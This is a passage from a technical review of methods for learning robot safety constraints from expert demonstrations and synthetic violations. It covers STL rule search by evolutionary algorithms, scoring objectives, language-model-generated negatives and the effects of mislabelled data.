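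That tolerance for errors may not carry over to safety rules. A robot learning to follow instructions is trained on many examples of each kind of movement, so the good ones can outweigh the bad. But a constraint learner trained on a harmless ending labelled as a violation may learn to forbid something safe, and if the demonstrations don't include that behaviour, the data contains no evidence that the label is wrong.

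A formal check can at least ensure that the trajectory matches its description. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a language model to translate a description, such as one car cutting in front of another, into an STL formula. A program checks the formula and returns any errors for the model to fix. A solver then makes the smallest change to an ordinary traffic scene that satisfies the formula. Finally, a monitor rejects the resulting scene if it does not satisfy the formula.

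If the solver adjusts both cars at once, the clauses that keep the threatened car safe can push the other car away and cancel the cut-in. Zeng and colleagues therefore let each clause move only the one vehicle it is assigned to. The solver first plans the cut-in against a car that has not yet reacted, then works out that car's reaction. Starting from written descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public driving data could represent.

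Zeng and colleagues built the system to test and train driving software, but a constraint learner could treat the car that cuts in as the violator. Making the smallest change would also keep the negatives close to real driving, where they can be more informative about a limit than wild collisions would be. But an STL formula for a dangerous gap needs a number. If the language model writes 5 m, the solver will tend to produce gaps just under 5 m, whatever the recorded drivers considered safe. A learner that has to reject those gaps will make the language model's number part of its rule. *EvoPlan*'s procedures mostly avoid this by specifying a direction instead of a distance.

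The choice of number can matter a great deal. When Zeng and colleagues trained driving software on their scenes, the size of the improvement depended on the following distance, in seconds, that one clause required of the reacting car, and not on how the scenes were generated.

### Working out what would have happened

To write a convincing violation, a language model may have to reason about an event that did not occur. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s to a point 3 m away, where its path crosses a pedestrian's. When it arrives, the pedestrian is 1 m past the point, walking at 1 m/s. To turn this into a violation, the model might have to work out what would have happened if the robot had driven at 1.5 m/s.

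In the recording, the pedestrian reached the crossing point after 2 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would have arrived at the same time and hit them. At 3 m/s, it would have arrived after 1 second, when the pedestrian was still 1 m from the point. So "the robot drives faster" could describe either a collision or a 1 m gap, and a model has to infer the pedestrian's timing to tell which.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of inference with short computer programs that each use a hidden number. The language model is given the program, one input and its output, and has to predict the output for a different input with the same hidden number. For example, if a program adds the hidden number to its input and returns 7 for an input of 3, the hidden number must be 4, so an input of 5 would have given 9. The actual test programs are more complex, with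 branches and loops, and when several hidden numbers fit the output, the model has to find every possible answer.

For comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues also asked about the same programs with the hidden number revealed, so the models only had to do the calculation. Strong models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate when the number was hidden. They could usually run the program correctly but consistently struggled to work backwards from the observed output to the hidden number.

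These results are a reason for caution in using a language model to decide whether an altered recording is dangerous, but they don't rule it out. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Reinforcement learning on simple programs raised the accuracy of smaller models on new kinds of program by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and the improvement carried over to mathematical word problems. A simulator can also do part of the reasoning. If the language model proposes that the robot drive faster, the simulator can replay the pedestrian's movement and calculate the clearance at each speed.

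None of these experiments measures what a language model contributes to a learned safety rule. Nukapotula and colleagues tested their search without any altered recordings, but never with the ten procedures but without the model. They also do not explain how the model's proposals become signal values. If every procedure runs once on each recording, the model supplies only one in eleven negatives, so its negatives could be useless without changing the overall results much. The exception for crowds, which is the clause in the pavement rule that looks most like a social norm, can be traced to a procedure. Researchers could test the model's contribution directly by refitting the rule without the model-written violations and checking whether any clauses disappear.

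### Where the idea of wrongdoing comes from

The main objection to altering demonstrations is that the learner can find only the kinds of wrongdoing that somebody put into the generator. Nukapotula and colleagues accept this limitation and state that their guarantees cover only the norms their procedures and signals represent. If the designers think of speeding and crowding but not of blocking dropped kerbs, the learned rule will let the robot block them. A critic could add that designers who can list everything a robot might do wrong have little need to learn the rules from recordings.

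The reply is that it is much easier to recognise a kind of violation than to know exactly where it begins. Anyone can say that a robot should not crowd people, but the 0.48 m limit came from the recordings. If the designers had written the rule, they might have chosen a round number such as 1 m, but the operators often came closer than that without any apparent harm.

Demonstrations can also be used to correct a designer's mistake. Suppose the designer believes that a robot should never reverse near people, but operators reversed it near people in a third of the demonstrations. Recordings altered to show this supposed violation will resemble many of the demonstrations, and a rule against all reversing near people would reject a third of them. A search for rules that must accept the demonstrations will drop that rule.

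But this protection covers only what operators do. If the route never required a left turn and the designer believes left turns are dangerous, no recording contradicts the belief, and the robot learns never to turn left. Whether a change makes behaviour more dangerous may also depend on the setting. Moving more slowly is usually safer on a pavement, but a car that crawls along a motorway is a hazard, and a learner cannot learn this from a generator that only speeds cars up.

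A language model may correctly identify a slow car on a motorway as dangerous, or a dropped kerb as a place a robot should avoid. It may also be wrong about how people behave on a particular pavement. If its output rests on the false assumption that pedestrians mind being overtaken on the left, and the operators happened always to overtake on the right, the recordings will contain no evidence against it.

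## How evolutionary search fits a rule to the two sets

The learner has to find a rule that accepts the demonstrations and rejects the synthetic negatives. This is easy if only one number in the rule is unknown. For the four passes in the earlier example, a program could try every minimum clearance from 0 to 1 m in steps of 1 cm and keep the best of the 101 candidates.

Fitting a rule is much harder if the program must also decide which signals to include and how to combine them. *EvoPlan*'s pavement rule uses 17 signals. Even if each signal could have only one of ten limits or no limit, there would be 11¹⁷ candidates, or about 5 × 10¹⁷. Fitting the limits one signal at a time, as percentile bounds do, avoids searching all these combinations, but it fails for a clause such as "keep 0.6 m away unless three or more people are around". On its own, "keep 0.6 m away" rejects acceptable passes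 in crowds, and "have three or more people around" rejects every drive along an empty pavement.

A program can't find that clause through small adjustments alone either. It can move a limit from 0.50 to 0.51 m and check whether the fit improves, but it can't move gradually from "and" to "or". Evolutionary search avoids this problem because it only needs a score for each complete candidate.

### The basic algorithm

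Most versions of the algorithm follow these steps:

1. Write each candidate rule as a tree. In "always (crowd of at least 3 or clearance of at least 0.6 m)", "always" is at the top, "or" is below it, and the two threshold statements are the leaves.
2. Create an initial population of candidates, usually a mixture of simple rules and random ones.
3. Score each candidate on the demonstrations and the negatives, and subtract a penalty for complexity.
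4. Select parents, favouring candidates with high scores. In tournament selection, for example, the program picks a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them.
5. Make new candidates from the parents. Mutation changes one part of a tree, such as a threshold or an operator. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another.
6. Score the new candidates, keep the best, and repeat until a rule is good enough or the time runs out.

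Suppose one parent is "always (clearance of at least 0.5 m) and always (speed of at most 2 m/s)", and the other is the crowd rule from step 1. If crossover swaps the clearance statement in the first parent with everything below "always" in the second, one child is a rule with both the crowd exception and the speed limit. The other is just "always (clearance of at least 0.5 m)". Which child survives depends on their scores, so the program needs no separate test of which is more sensible.

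A population also lets the program keep several partial solutions. A program that kept only its best rule might discard the crowd exception because the rule containing it had a bad speed limit.

### EvoPlan's grammar and the rule it found

A grammar defines which trees the search may build. Nukapotula and colleagues allow "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually", with optional time windows on the last two. The leaves compare a signal with a threshold or check whether the robot is inside a given zone. The paper's list of leaves includes distance to obstacles, distance to people, speed and battery level, but the learned rule also uses signals missing from the list, such as turning rate.

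A mutation can change a threshold, shift a time window, replace a leaf, insert "always" or "eventually", or join formulas with "and" or "or". Crossover swaps branches between formulas that use compatible signals. The search uses OpenEvolve, a program in which a language model proposes edits to code and an automatic score determines which edits are kept.

A finished formula has to pass four tests:

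- it has positive robustness on expert recordings that the search did not use
- it accepts few of the negatives
- its complexity stays within a limit
- a human reviewer can interpret it.

These tests guard against common failures that Nukapotula and colleagues describe, such as formulas that fit only one route or are always true. They also check that the robot can measure every signal in the rule while running.

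The 17 clauses of the pavement rule include the following, with units inferred from the signals:

| Signal | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed | at most 2.603 m/s |
| Acceleration | at most 3.213 m/s² |
| Clearance in front | at least 0.505 m |
| Clearance on the left | at least 0.500 m |
| Clearance on the right | at least 0.500 m |
| Clearance behind | at least 0.483 m |
| Clearance in any direction | at least 0.483 m |
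| Clearance in any direction, with fewer than three people around | at least 0.6 m |
| Time to collision | at least 0.452 s |

The grammar allows time windows, but the search rarely produced rules that used them, and the final rule has none. Sixteen of the clauses each set one limit on one signal, so a program could have fitted them separately, and only the crowd exception needed a search over combinations.

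The rule is also partly redundant. If "clearance in any direction" means the smallest of the four directional clearances, the front, left, right and rear limits already guarantee 0.483 m, so the separate clause for it changes nothing. The complexity penalty evidently wasn't strong enough to remove that clause.

More seriously, the limits don't work well together. At 2.603 m/s, a time to collision of 0.452 s means the robot is 1.18 m from a stationary person straight ahead. If the acceleration limit also applies to braking, the robot needs 1.05 m to stop, which leaves it about 12 cm from the person. The rule therefore allows situations where the robot can no longer keep the half-metre clearance the rule requires. Percentile bounds have the same weakness because they also limit each signal separately.

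### Where the objective puts a threshold

Nukapotula and colleagues give the score that the search maximises as

(mean robustness on the demonstrations) − λ·(mean of max(0, robustness) on the negatives) − λ_c·(complexity).

The first term rewards rules that the demonstrations satisfy by a wide margin. The second penalises rules that accept negatives, and λ sets its strength. Because of the maximum with zero, a negative that the rule rejects adds no penalty, however badly it breaks the rule.

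The running example shows how this score determines the limit. The demonstrations have minimum clearances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m. Suppose the negatives have clearances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m, and λ is 2. We can leave out the complexity term because every candidate has the same form, "clearance is always at least c".

| Limit c | Mean robustness, demonstrations | Mean positive robustness, negatives | Score |
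|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 m | 0.625 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 m | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 m | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 m | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 m | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

A limit of 0.5 m accepts all the demonstrations and rejects all the negatives, but it scores no better than a limit of 0 m, which forbids nothing. Any limit between 0.2 and 0.3 m gets the highest score, 0.375, even though a limit of 0.25 m accepts two of the four negatives.

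This happens because the score keeps rising with extra margin on demonstrations that the rule already accepts. Lowering the limit by 1 cm always adds 0.01 to the first term. It also raises the penalty by 0.01λ times the share of negatives that the rule accepts, so the score improves until that share reaches 1/λ. With λ = 2, the best rule accepts half the negatives, and with λ = 4 it accepts a quarter. Even a very large λ raises the best limit only to 0.4 m, the clearance of the mildest negative. If λ is below 1, the score keeps improving as the limit falls, even after the rule forbids nothing.

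The demonstrations affect how high the best score is but not which limit achieves it. That limit depends only on λ and the negatives, so it moves when the designer changes how the negatives are made. The next table applies the score to the shifted passes from the earlier example of perturbed demonstrations, again with λ = 2:

| Shift towards the pedestrian | Altered clearances (m) | Limits with the best score |
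|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 m |

With the smallest shift, most of the best-scoring limits reject at least one demonstration. With the largest shift, all the best-scoring limits let the robot come closer than any operator did.

### Why the published thresholds look different

Nukapotula and colleagues report that the negatives do not set the thresholds in their rule, because the thresholds barely moved when the perturbations changed in size. In July they also wrote that the thresholds match the demonstrators' most extreme values. Their November version drops that statement and says only that the search fitted the thresholds and nobody set them by hand. For a single threshold, the printed score would produce neither the stability nor the match with the extremes.

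One possible reason is that the formula for the score has no penalty for trivial rules, although the text introducing the score mentions one. A penalty that grew as the rule became looser could push the limit back up towards the demonstrations.

The acceptance tests could also exclude the loosest rules. A limit of 0.25 m accepts half the negatives in the example, so it would fail any test with a reasonable cap on accepted negatives. Rejecting all four negatives requires a limit above 0.4 m, and positive robustness on every demonstration requires a limit below 0.5 m. Testing for both would narrow the range to between 0.4 m and 0.5 m but would not select a single value.

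The other clauses may matter too, because a rule joined by "and" takes the smallest robustness among its clauses. The pavement rule limits the steering command to 1.000, so if an operator reached 1.000 even once in a recording, the steering clause has a robustness of zero. The whole rule then cannot score above zero on that recording, however low the clearance limit is. If most recordings are like this, loosening the clearance limit alone would do little to raise the score, although the search could still raise it by loosening both limits together.

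The language model might also have read the extreme values from the recordings and written them into the formula. The later search would then only have needed to keep them unchanged.

Using min(0, robustness) in the first term of the score would remove the problem, because the term would still penalise rejected demonstrations but would not reward extra margin. In the running example, every limit from 0.4 to 0.5 m would then score zero and every other limit would score less, so a preference for tight rules would select 0.5 m. Nukapotula and colleagues do not describe clipping the demonstrations' robustness in this way. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed formula should check where its thresholds end up, because a high score does not mean that the rule is close to the experts' limits.

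### Constraints for business processes

Operations researchers had used evolutionary search on one-class data before *EvoPlan*. A company that wants to optimise a process, such as making wine, needs a mathematical model with an objective, such as quality, and constraints that define which combinations of settings are possible. Experts usually write these constraints by hand, over many rounds of correction.

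Tomasz Pawlak and Krzysztof Krawiec generate constraints automatically in *Synthesis of Constraints for Mathematical Programming with One-Class Genetic Programming* (2019). They use genetic programming, an evolutionary search over trees that represent formulas or programs, to find linear or non-linear constraints that fit recorded states of a process in normal operation. An engineer can then add any objective and pass the model to a standard solver. They tested the method on three families of benchmark problems, with results they call promising, and used it to optimise a real wine-making process.

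The data are one-class for the same reason as in robotics. Examples of process states are relatively easy to collect by monitoring the process, according to a description of a related project published by NCN, Poland's national science funder.

Evolution can also work on numbers instead of trees. Pawlak's *Synthesis of Mathematical Programming models with one-class evolutionary strategies* (2019) applies evolution strategies to linear and quadratic models. An evolution strategy typically represents a candidate as a list of numbers, such as the coefficients a, b and c in a·x + b·y ≤ c, and creates new candidates by adding random noise to those numbers. This suits problems where the form of the constraint is known but its coefficients are not.

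A constraint of this form can also link two signals. For a robot, the constraint "speed minus twice the clearance is at most 1" would allow 2 m/s at a clearance of 0.5 m but only 1.6 m/s at 0.3 m. However, these models describe one state at a time, so they cannot express a rule about the order of events.

### Searching against a trained policy

Rules about order are the subject of Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*. They use a logic similar to STL that also includes "until", which can express a rule such as "stay away from the blue area until you have reached the green one". Their method gets its negatives from a policy trained for reward, like the ICRL loop, but fits the rule with evolutionary search. Each round has two parts:

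1. Evolutionary search looks for a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many of the earlier policies' trajectories as possible violate.
2. The program trains a new policy to collect as much reward as it can while obeying that formula. Trajectories from this policy that satisfy the formula become additional negatives for the next round.

As in the ICRL loop, each new policy finds shortcuts that the current rule still allows, and the next formula has to reject them.

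The search begins with simple formulas that apply "next", "always", "eventually", "until" or "release" to threshold statements. "Release", a counterpart of "until", requires one condition to hold up to and including the moment another becomes true. With κ state variables, there are 6κ + 8κ² such formulas. The most complicated task has 22 variables, which would give 4,004 starting formulas, and joining pairs of them with "and" or "or" would give about 16 million more. Cho and colleagues therefore use only some of the variables for the starting formulas, and add random trees for variety.

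The thresholds in a tree are blank at first. For each tree, the program fits them with dual annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse value to avoid getting stuck. It then calculates the tree's fitness as

(share of policy trajectories that violate the rule) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies it, otherwise 0).

This fitness counts violations instead of averaging margins, so loosening a rule that already accepts the demonstrations does not raise its fitness. In the running example, a limit of 0.25 m has a fitness of 0.5, and any limit between 0.4 and 0.5 m has a fitness of 1. A limit of exactly 0.5 m has a fitness of 0, because a demonstration must have robustness above zero to count as satisfying the rule.

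Like the preference for the smallest rule, this fitness function is sensitive to a single bad recording, because one careless pass at 0.2 m gives every limit of 0.2 m or more a fitness of zero. The average used in *EvoPlan* is less sensitive.

To discourage long formulas, Cho and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to (n − 2)², where n is the number of nodes in the tree. "Clearance is always at least 0.5 m" has two nodes, so its penalty is zero. A tree with five nodes has a penalty factor of 9. *EvoPlan*'s pavement rule, written as a tree, would have 52 nodes and a factor of 2,500. This penalty would strongly favour a short rule about order over a long list of limits.

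The search stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every other trajectory, or after four or five steps. This stopping rule becomes questionable as the policy improves. Once the policy behaves like the experts, a formula that still rejects its trajectories may depend on a harmless difference between the two. Cho and colleagues partly address this after the last round by choosing, from all the rounds, the formula whose policy acts most like the experts in the states the experts visited.

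The experiments covered two navigation tasks with 20 demonstrations each, and two manipulation tasks, wiping a surface and fitting a peg into a shallow hole, with 100 each. In the first navigation task, the true rule required the robot to stay more than 0.2 from red areas, and to stay more than 0.25 from blue areas until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned rule arranged these conditions slightly differently and had thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

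The next table uses one learned rule per task. It shows how often trajectories that obeyed the learned rule still broke the true one, and gives their reward as a fraction of the experts':

| Task | Broke the true rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and blue until green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wipe with enough force | 0% | 0.97 |
| Insert a peg while keeping contact | 11.2% | 0.95 |

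These violations come from errors in the learned rule, because the test excluded trajectories in which the policy broke that rule. The search found useful formulas for all four tasks, but on the ordering task, almost one in five paths that satisfied the learned rule violated the true constraint.

Across the training tasks, ILCL's policies broke the true rules less often than those of three gradient-trained constraint learners, including the original ICRL method. In new settings, ILCL's policies again broke the rules least often, but they still did so 63.3% of the time in peg insertion. Cho and colleagues attribute this high rate partly to counting a trajectory as a violation if it breaks the rule for a single step, and partly to a training method that treats the rule as a soft constraint.

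The three gradient-trained methods evaluate each state and action separately, so they cannot represent "until" unless someone adds a signal for what the robot has already done. The comparison therefore doesn't show that evolution searches better than gradient descent. A fairer test would give a gradient-trained learner the same memory of past events, or restrict the evolutionary search to rules about single states.

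### Letting a language model rewrite the program

Random mutations often produce nonsense, such as a limit on battery level in a rule about pedestrians. A language model can instead propose changes based on the cases a candidate rule got wrong. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to learn rewards written as Python programs. A reward program scores states and forbids nothing, but the search must likewise separate expert behaviour from other behaviour.

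The language model first writes several reward programs after looking at expert trajectories. In each later generation it receives the code of a parent program, some of the states that the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes an improved version. There is no crossover. The fitness of a program r is

mean of log D(s) over expert states + mean of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states,

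where D(s), which is between 0 and 1, is higher when r gives the state a higher reward. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e raised to the fitness, so a program with a fitness of −0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a fitness of −1.5.

The source of the negatives differs between experiments. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, they come from an agent acting at random. In the simulated robot tasks, the program also trains a policy on the current reward and adds its trajectories to the negatives. It does this ten times. For tasks in a phone's clock app, the negatives come from people using other apps, such as the calculator.

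The clock negatives look too easy, because a program could reject all of them by checking only whether the clock app was open, without learning how to set a timer. Sapora and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the language model move expert states that don't complete the task into the negative set, so the program also has to recognise when the task is done.

In BabyAI, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the learned programs to separate all the expert states in the test data from the negative ones. With enough expert trajectories, the programs reached an accuracy of 0.95 using a single negative trajectory. This suggests that the language model could infer much of the rule from the demonstrations and its own knowledge, at least in a world with few kinds of object.

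For the simulated robots, Sapora and colleagues compared agents trained with the learned programs against agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two neural-network methods that learn from demonstrations. The table gives average returns over five runs. The GRACE column shows results for programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight language model. The methods in the last two columns used 200 expert trajectories.

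| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Both neural networks did better than GRACE on Humanoid, which has the most complicated state, although Sapora and colleagues claim that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the other methods. They acknowledge that GRACE struggles on Humanoid, and suggest that the language model has difficulty reasoning about long lists of numbers. The differences on Hopper and Walker are small compared with the variation between runs.

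In BabyAI, GRACE's advantage was much larger. A single agent trained on several tasks succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE and 31% with GAIL, although GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. But GRACE's programs received a symbolic grid that labels every object, while GAIL's network received images, so the difference reflects the inputs as well as the search.

### Evolution compared with other methods

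Evolutionary search cannot prove that it has found the best rule. If it finds no rule that separates the two sets, there may be none, or the search may have stopped too early. This matters for safety because, when a clause is missing from the rule, an engineer can't tell whether the data don't support it or the program never tried it.

An integer program can settle such questions when there is a finite list of possible clauses. Suppose a program lists only clauses that every demonstration satisfies, and wants the shortest set that rejects every negative. It gives each clause j a value u_j, which is 1 if the rule includes the clause and 0 if not, and then minimises the sum of all u_j under the condition that

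for every negative, the values u_j of the clauses that reject it add up to at least 1.

A solver that runs to completion finds the shortest rule that can be made from the list, or proves that no such rule works. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's integer program similarly proves that certain cells must be forbidden. These proofs cover only the clauses or cells on the list, and they depend on the quality of the negatives. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a rule like *EvoPlan*'s, made of short "always" clauses, solving over a list of all single limits and two-signal exceptions might still be manageable, and would show whether the search had missed a shorter rule.

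Decision trees usually need much less computation. They choose one split at a time without reconsidering earlier ones, so they can process thousands of recordings quickly. Kudła and Pawlak (2018), in *One-class synthesis of constraints for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming with C4.5 decision trees*, use them for the same task as the business-process methods, turning a sample of possible states into constraints for a standard solver. The result is readable if the tree is small. But this approach can miss a combination of signals if the first split looks useless on its own. An ordinary tree that examines one state at a time also can't learn an "until" rule.

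Neural networks trained by gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers at once and work directly from camera images. Sapora and colleagues accept that networks handle such inputs better than code does. Networks also aren't guaranteed to find the best rule, and an engineer usually can't read the result. Baert and colleagues designed a logic network that an engineer can read, but they had to fix the general form of its formula before training.

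Evolutionary search is most useful when the rule has to be readable and nobody knows its form in advance, but it takes many trials. The GRACE experiments needed an average of about 2,000 calls to a language model for each robot task. ILCL has to fit the thresholds of every tree it considers and train a new policy in every round. *EvoPlan* fits its rule once from recordings and doesn't train a policy, so its search should take less computation than ILCL's, although it still needs a language model to propose the edits.

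It isn't clear that a language model needs a population. Nukapotula and colleagues tested this for *EvoPlan*'s planner, which puts a robot's actions in order, but not for its safety rules. On 100 block-stacking problems with misleading names for the actions, a simple loop that kept repairing one plan solved 88, while two runs with a population solved 82 and 74. On the problems that all three runs solved, the population's plans were shorter, averaging 1.25 actions more than the shortest possible plan, compared with 2.24 for the loop. If the same held for safety rules, a population would produce shorter rules but wouldn't make the search more likely to find one.

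The gap between 82 and 74 also shows how much two runs of the same search can differ. Engineers fitting a safety rule can use this variation by running the search several times with different random choices. A clause that appears in only some runs may be unnecessary for separating the two sets, and a threshold that differs between runs may lie in a gap with no examples. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run uses the same negatives and would reproduce any mistake in them.

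## How often synthetic negatives are real violations

Any program that generates synthetic violations will sometimes label harmless behaviour as a violation. The damage depends on where the mislabelled behaviour lies and how the learner fits its rule.

Suppose the operator in the running example has a real limit of 0.4 m, and a program adds three real violations, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m, to the four demonstrations. A learner that puts its limit halfway between the mildest negative and the closest demonstration correctly chooses 0.4 m. The program then adds a pass at 0.45 m and labels it a violation, although the operator would have accepted it. The halfway point moves to 0.475 m, so the robot now has to avoid passes at 0.45 m. A learner that prefers the tightest rule would choose 0.5 m with or without the wrong label, so it would forbid those passes in either case.

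If the harmless pass is at 0.7 m instead, a learner that minimises its mistakes leaves the limit where it was, because rejecting that pass would also mean rejecting the demonstrations at 0.5 and 0.6 m. But if three harmless passes at 0.7 m are wrongly labelled as violations, a limit just above 0.7 m makes two mistakes and a limit of 0.4 m makes three, so the learner chooses the higher limit and rejects half the demonstrations. A generator that repeats one error can therefore do more harm than one that makes a few unrelated errors.

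### CF-KKT's negatives and the hidden rules

Zhang and colleagues could count the wrong labels in CF-KKT because they knew the true constraint in each of their simulations. They took the altered runs that the method had selected for earning more than the expert's controls, and checked every state against that constraint. The learner never saw the results. The table gives averages over ten random seeds:

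| Robot | Runs with a violation | States in violation | In violation at first step | In violation at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100% | 84.8% | 87% | 81% |
| BlockedAnt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BlockedHopper | 92.2% | 74.9% | 8% | 72% |
| Walker | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 95% |
| HalfCheetah | 95.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 83% |

The optimality proof implies that every value in the first column would be 100% if the expert were optimal and the models were perfect. With learned models, between 0% and 7.8% of the selected runs were harmless from start to finish.

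Labels on single states are less reliable. In an average BlockedHopper run, about 6 of the 24 states broke no rule. The HalfCheetah rule limits position, and new controls have to change the robot's speed before they can change its position much. No HalfCheetah run was in violation at the first step, so a learner that labelled that step as forbidden would have been wrong every time. Most runs must have crossed the limit within the next few steps, because the average violation rate over all 24 steps was 86.7%.

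An STL learner can use a label on a whole run directly, because an "always" rule rejects a run for one bad moment. Such labels are harder to use for a network like CF-KKT's, which scores one state at a time and is trained to raise its scores along the whole run. The loss doesn't identify which states are forbidden, though it can be satisfied without forbidding the harmless ones. With a margin of 1, for example, a BlockedHopper run would satisfy it if the 18 forbidden states scored 1.33 and the 6 harmless ones scored 0.

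The final rule for BlockedHopper was much too strict. It accepted 24.1% of the transitions in the archive of possibly unsafe behaviour, while the true constraint allows 45.3%. Wrong labels are probably not the only cause, because the rule for BlockedAnt was also too strict (it accepted 52.8%, while the true constraint allows 63.2%) even though all its negatives were real violations.

The high percentages are also less impressive where violations are common. About 74% of the transitions in Walker's archive break the speed limit, so the selected states broke it only 1.31 times as often as the archive's transitions overall. For Ant the ratio was 3.75. A comparison with the altered runs that CF-KKT discarded for earning too little would be more informative. On BlockedAnt, every selected run broke the limit on joint speeds at the first step. Strong random noise in the controls might cause that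 whether or not the run earned more reward, in which case the reward filter contributed little.

The test probably overstates how accurate the labels would be in practice, for two reasons. The learned dynamics model predicted the states that were checked, so a state can count as a real violation even if the real robot could not have reached it. The experts were also policies trained in simulation to maximise reward within the constraint, so they left fewer harmless shortcuts than a person would for CF-KKT to mislabel as violations.

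### When the experts break the rule

Experts can also break the rule, so demonstrations labelled acceptable may contain violations. In 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested how this affects four ICRL methods. The researchers made simulated experts take random actions during recorded demonstrations until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. They then trained policies with the constraints learned from those trajectories.

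As the share of bad trajectories rose, the policies broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. The two most vulnerable methods both train a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from generated behaviour. The original ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues was affected least, but it too did much worse when 80% of the trajectories were bad. The paper left the design of a robust method to future work.

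Random actions probably also made the experts clumsier, so the test mixes the effects of violations and clumsiness. A violation in a demonstration teaches the learner that something forbidden is allowed. In methods that learn from better-rewarded alternatives, a clumsy demonstration teaches the learner that something harmless is forbidden, because more harmless paths then have higher rewards than the expert's. A single demonstration could therefore make the learned rule too lenient in some places and too strict in others.

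### Treating generated paths as a mixture

A learner can avoid many wrong labels by not labelling individual generated states. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) assume that a path with a higher reward than the demonstrations probably violates the constraint somewhere but also contains harmless states. They leave that path's states unlabelled and treat only the demonstrated states as known to be allowed, which turns constraint learning into positive-unlabelled learning.

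Peng and Billard's program follows the ICRL loop but discards generated paths that earn too little to suggest a violation. To be kept, a path must earn at least (1 + α) times as much as the demonstration from the same starting point. With α = 0.05 and a demonstration worth 100, it needs 105, which allows for a slightly suboptimal expert. The formula only makes sense for positive rewards, since a demonstration worth −100 would let through a path worth −105. Peng and Billard set α to zero in the one task with negative rewards.

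The program then trains an ordinary classifier to tell demonstrated states from generated ones. Let f be the share of allowed states in the training data that come from demonstrations. Using the classifier's output to judge which states are allowed requires assuming that f is the same everywhere in the allowed region. Under this assumption, the expert and the policy would visit allowed states in the same proportions and differ only where the policy breaks the rule.

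Every demonstrated state is allowed, so for any state s,

P(demonstrated | s) = P(allowed | s) · P(demonstrated | allowed, s) = f · P(allowed | s).

A state is more likely to be allowed than forbidden when P(allowed | s) is above 0.5, which means the classifier's output is above 0.5f.

Suppose the data contain 100 demonstrated states and 250 generated ones, of which 150 are allowed. That makes 250 allowed states in total, so f is 100/250, or 0.4. An ideal classifier gives 0.4 at every allowed state and 0 at every forbidden one. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would therefore forbid every state, including the demonstrated ones, while a cut-off of 0.2 would classify them all correctly.

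In practice nobody knows how many generated states are allowed. One can estimate f as the classifier's highest output on any demonstrated state, assuming that this state is almost certainly allowed. Peng and Billard instead tuned f by hand, which gave cut-offs of 0.2 in two of their tests and 0.3 in the third.

Lowering the cut-off has the same effect as lowering ρ in the density rule of Steinwart and colleagues. At the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the learner forbids a place when generated states outweigh demonstrated ones there. At 0.2, generated states must outweigh demonstrated ones by four to one. Peng and Billard give the two sets equal total weight in training. With this weighting, if their assumption held exactly, generated states could never outweigh demonstrated ones in an allowed place, and the ordinary cut-off would work as long as some generated states were forbidden. So the lower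 cut-off seems to help mainly when the assumption is somewhat wrong.

Adjusting the classifier's cut-off can't help when the assumption that synthetic negatives are violations is badly wrong. If the operator always passes people on the left and the policy passes them on either side, no demonstrated states lie on the right. The classifier therefore outputs zero there, and any cut-off above zero forbids passing on the right.

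### Three tests and a memory buffer

Peng and Billard compared their method with that of Anwar and colleagues in three MuJoCo environments. In Point-Circle, a robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 10, but two walls confine it to a strip 12 wide. In Point-Obstacle, it has to get past an irregular obstacle to reach a target. In Ant-Wall, a four-legged robot with a 27-dimensional state must stay on one side of a wall. The program received 20 demonstrations for Point-Circle, 6 for Point-Obstacle and 45 for Ant-Wall.

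Averaged over five runs, the forbidden regions the new method learned in the first two environments overlapped more with the true ones, and its policies broke the constraint less often. In Ant-Wall, the two methods had similar results, and the new method's policy had no violations. In Point-Obstacle, where the new method had only six demonstrations, parts of the learned region were still wrong. Peng and Billard attribute this to the limits of learning constraints without prior knowledge.

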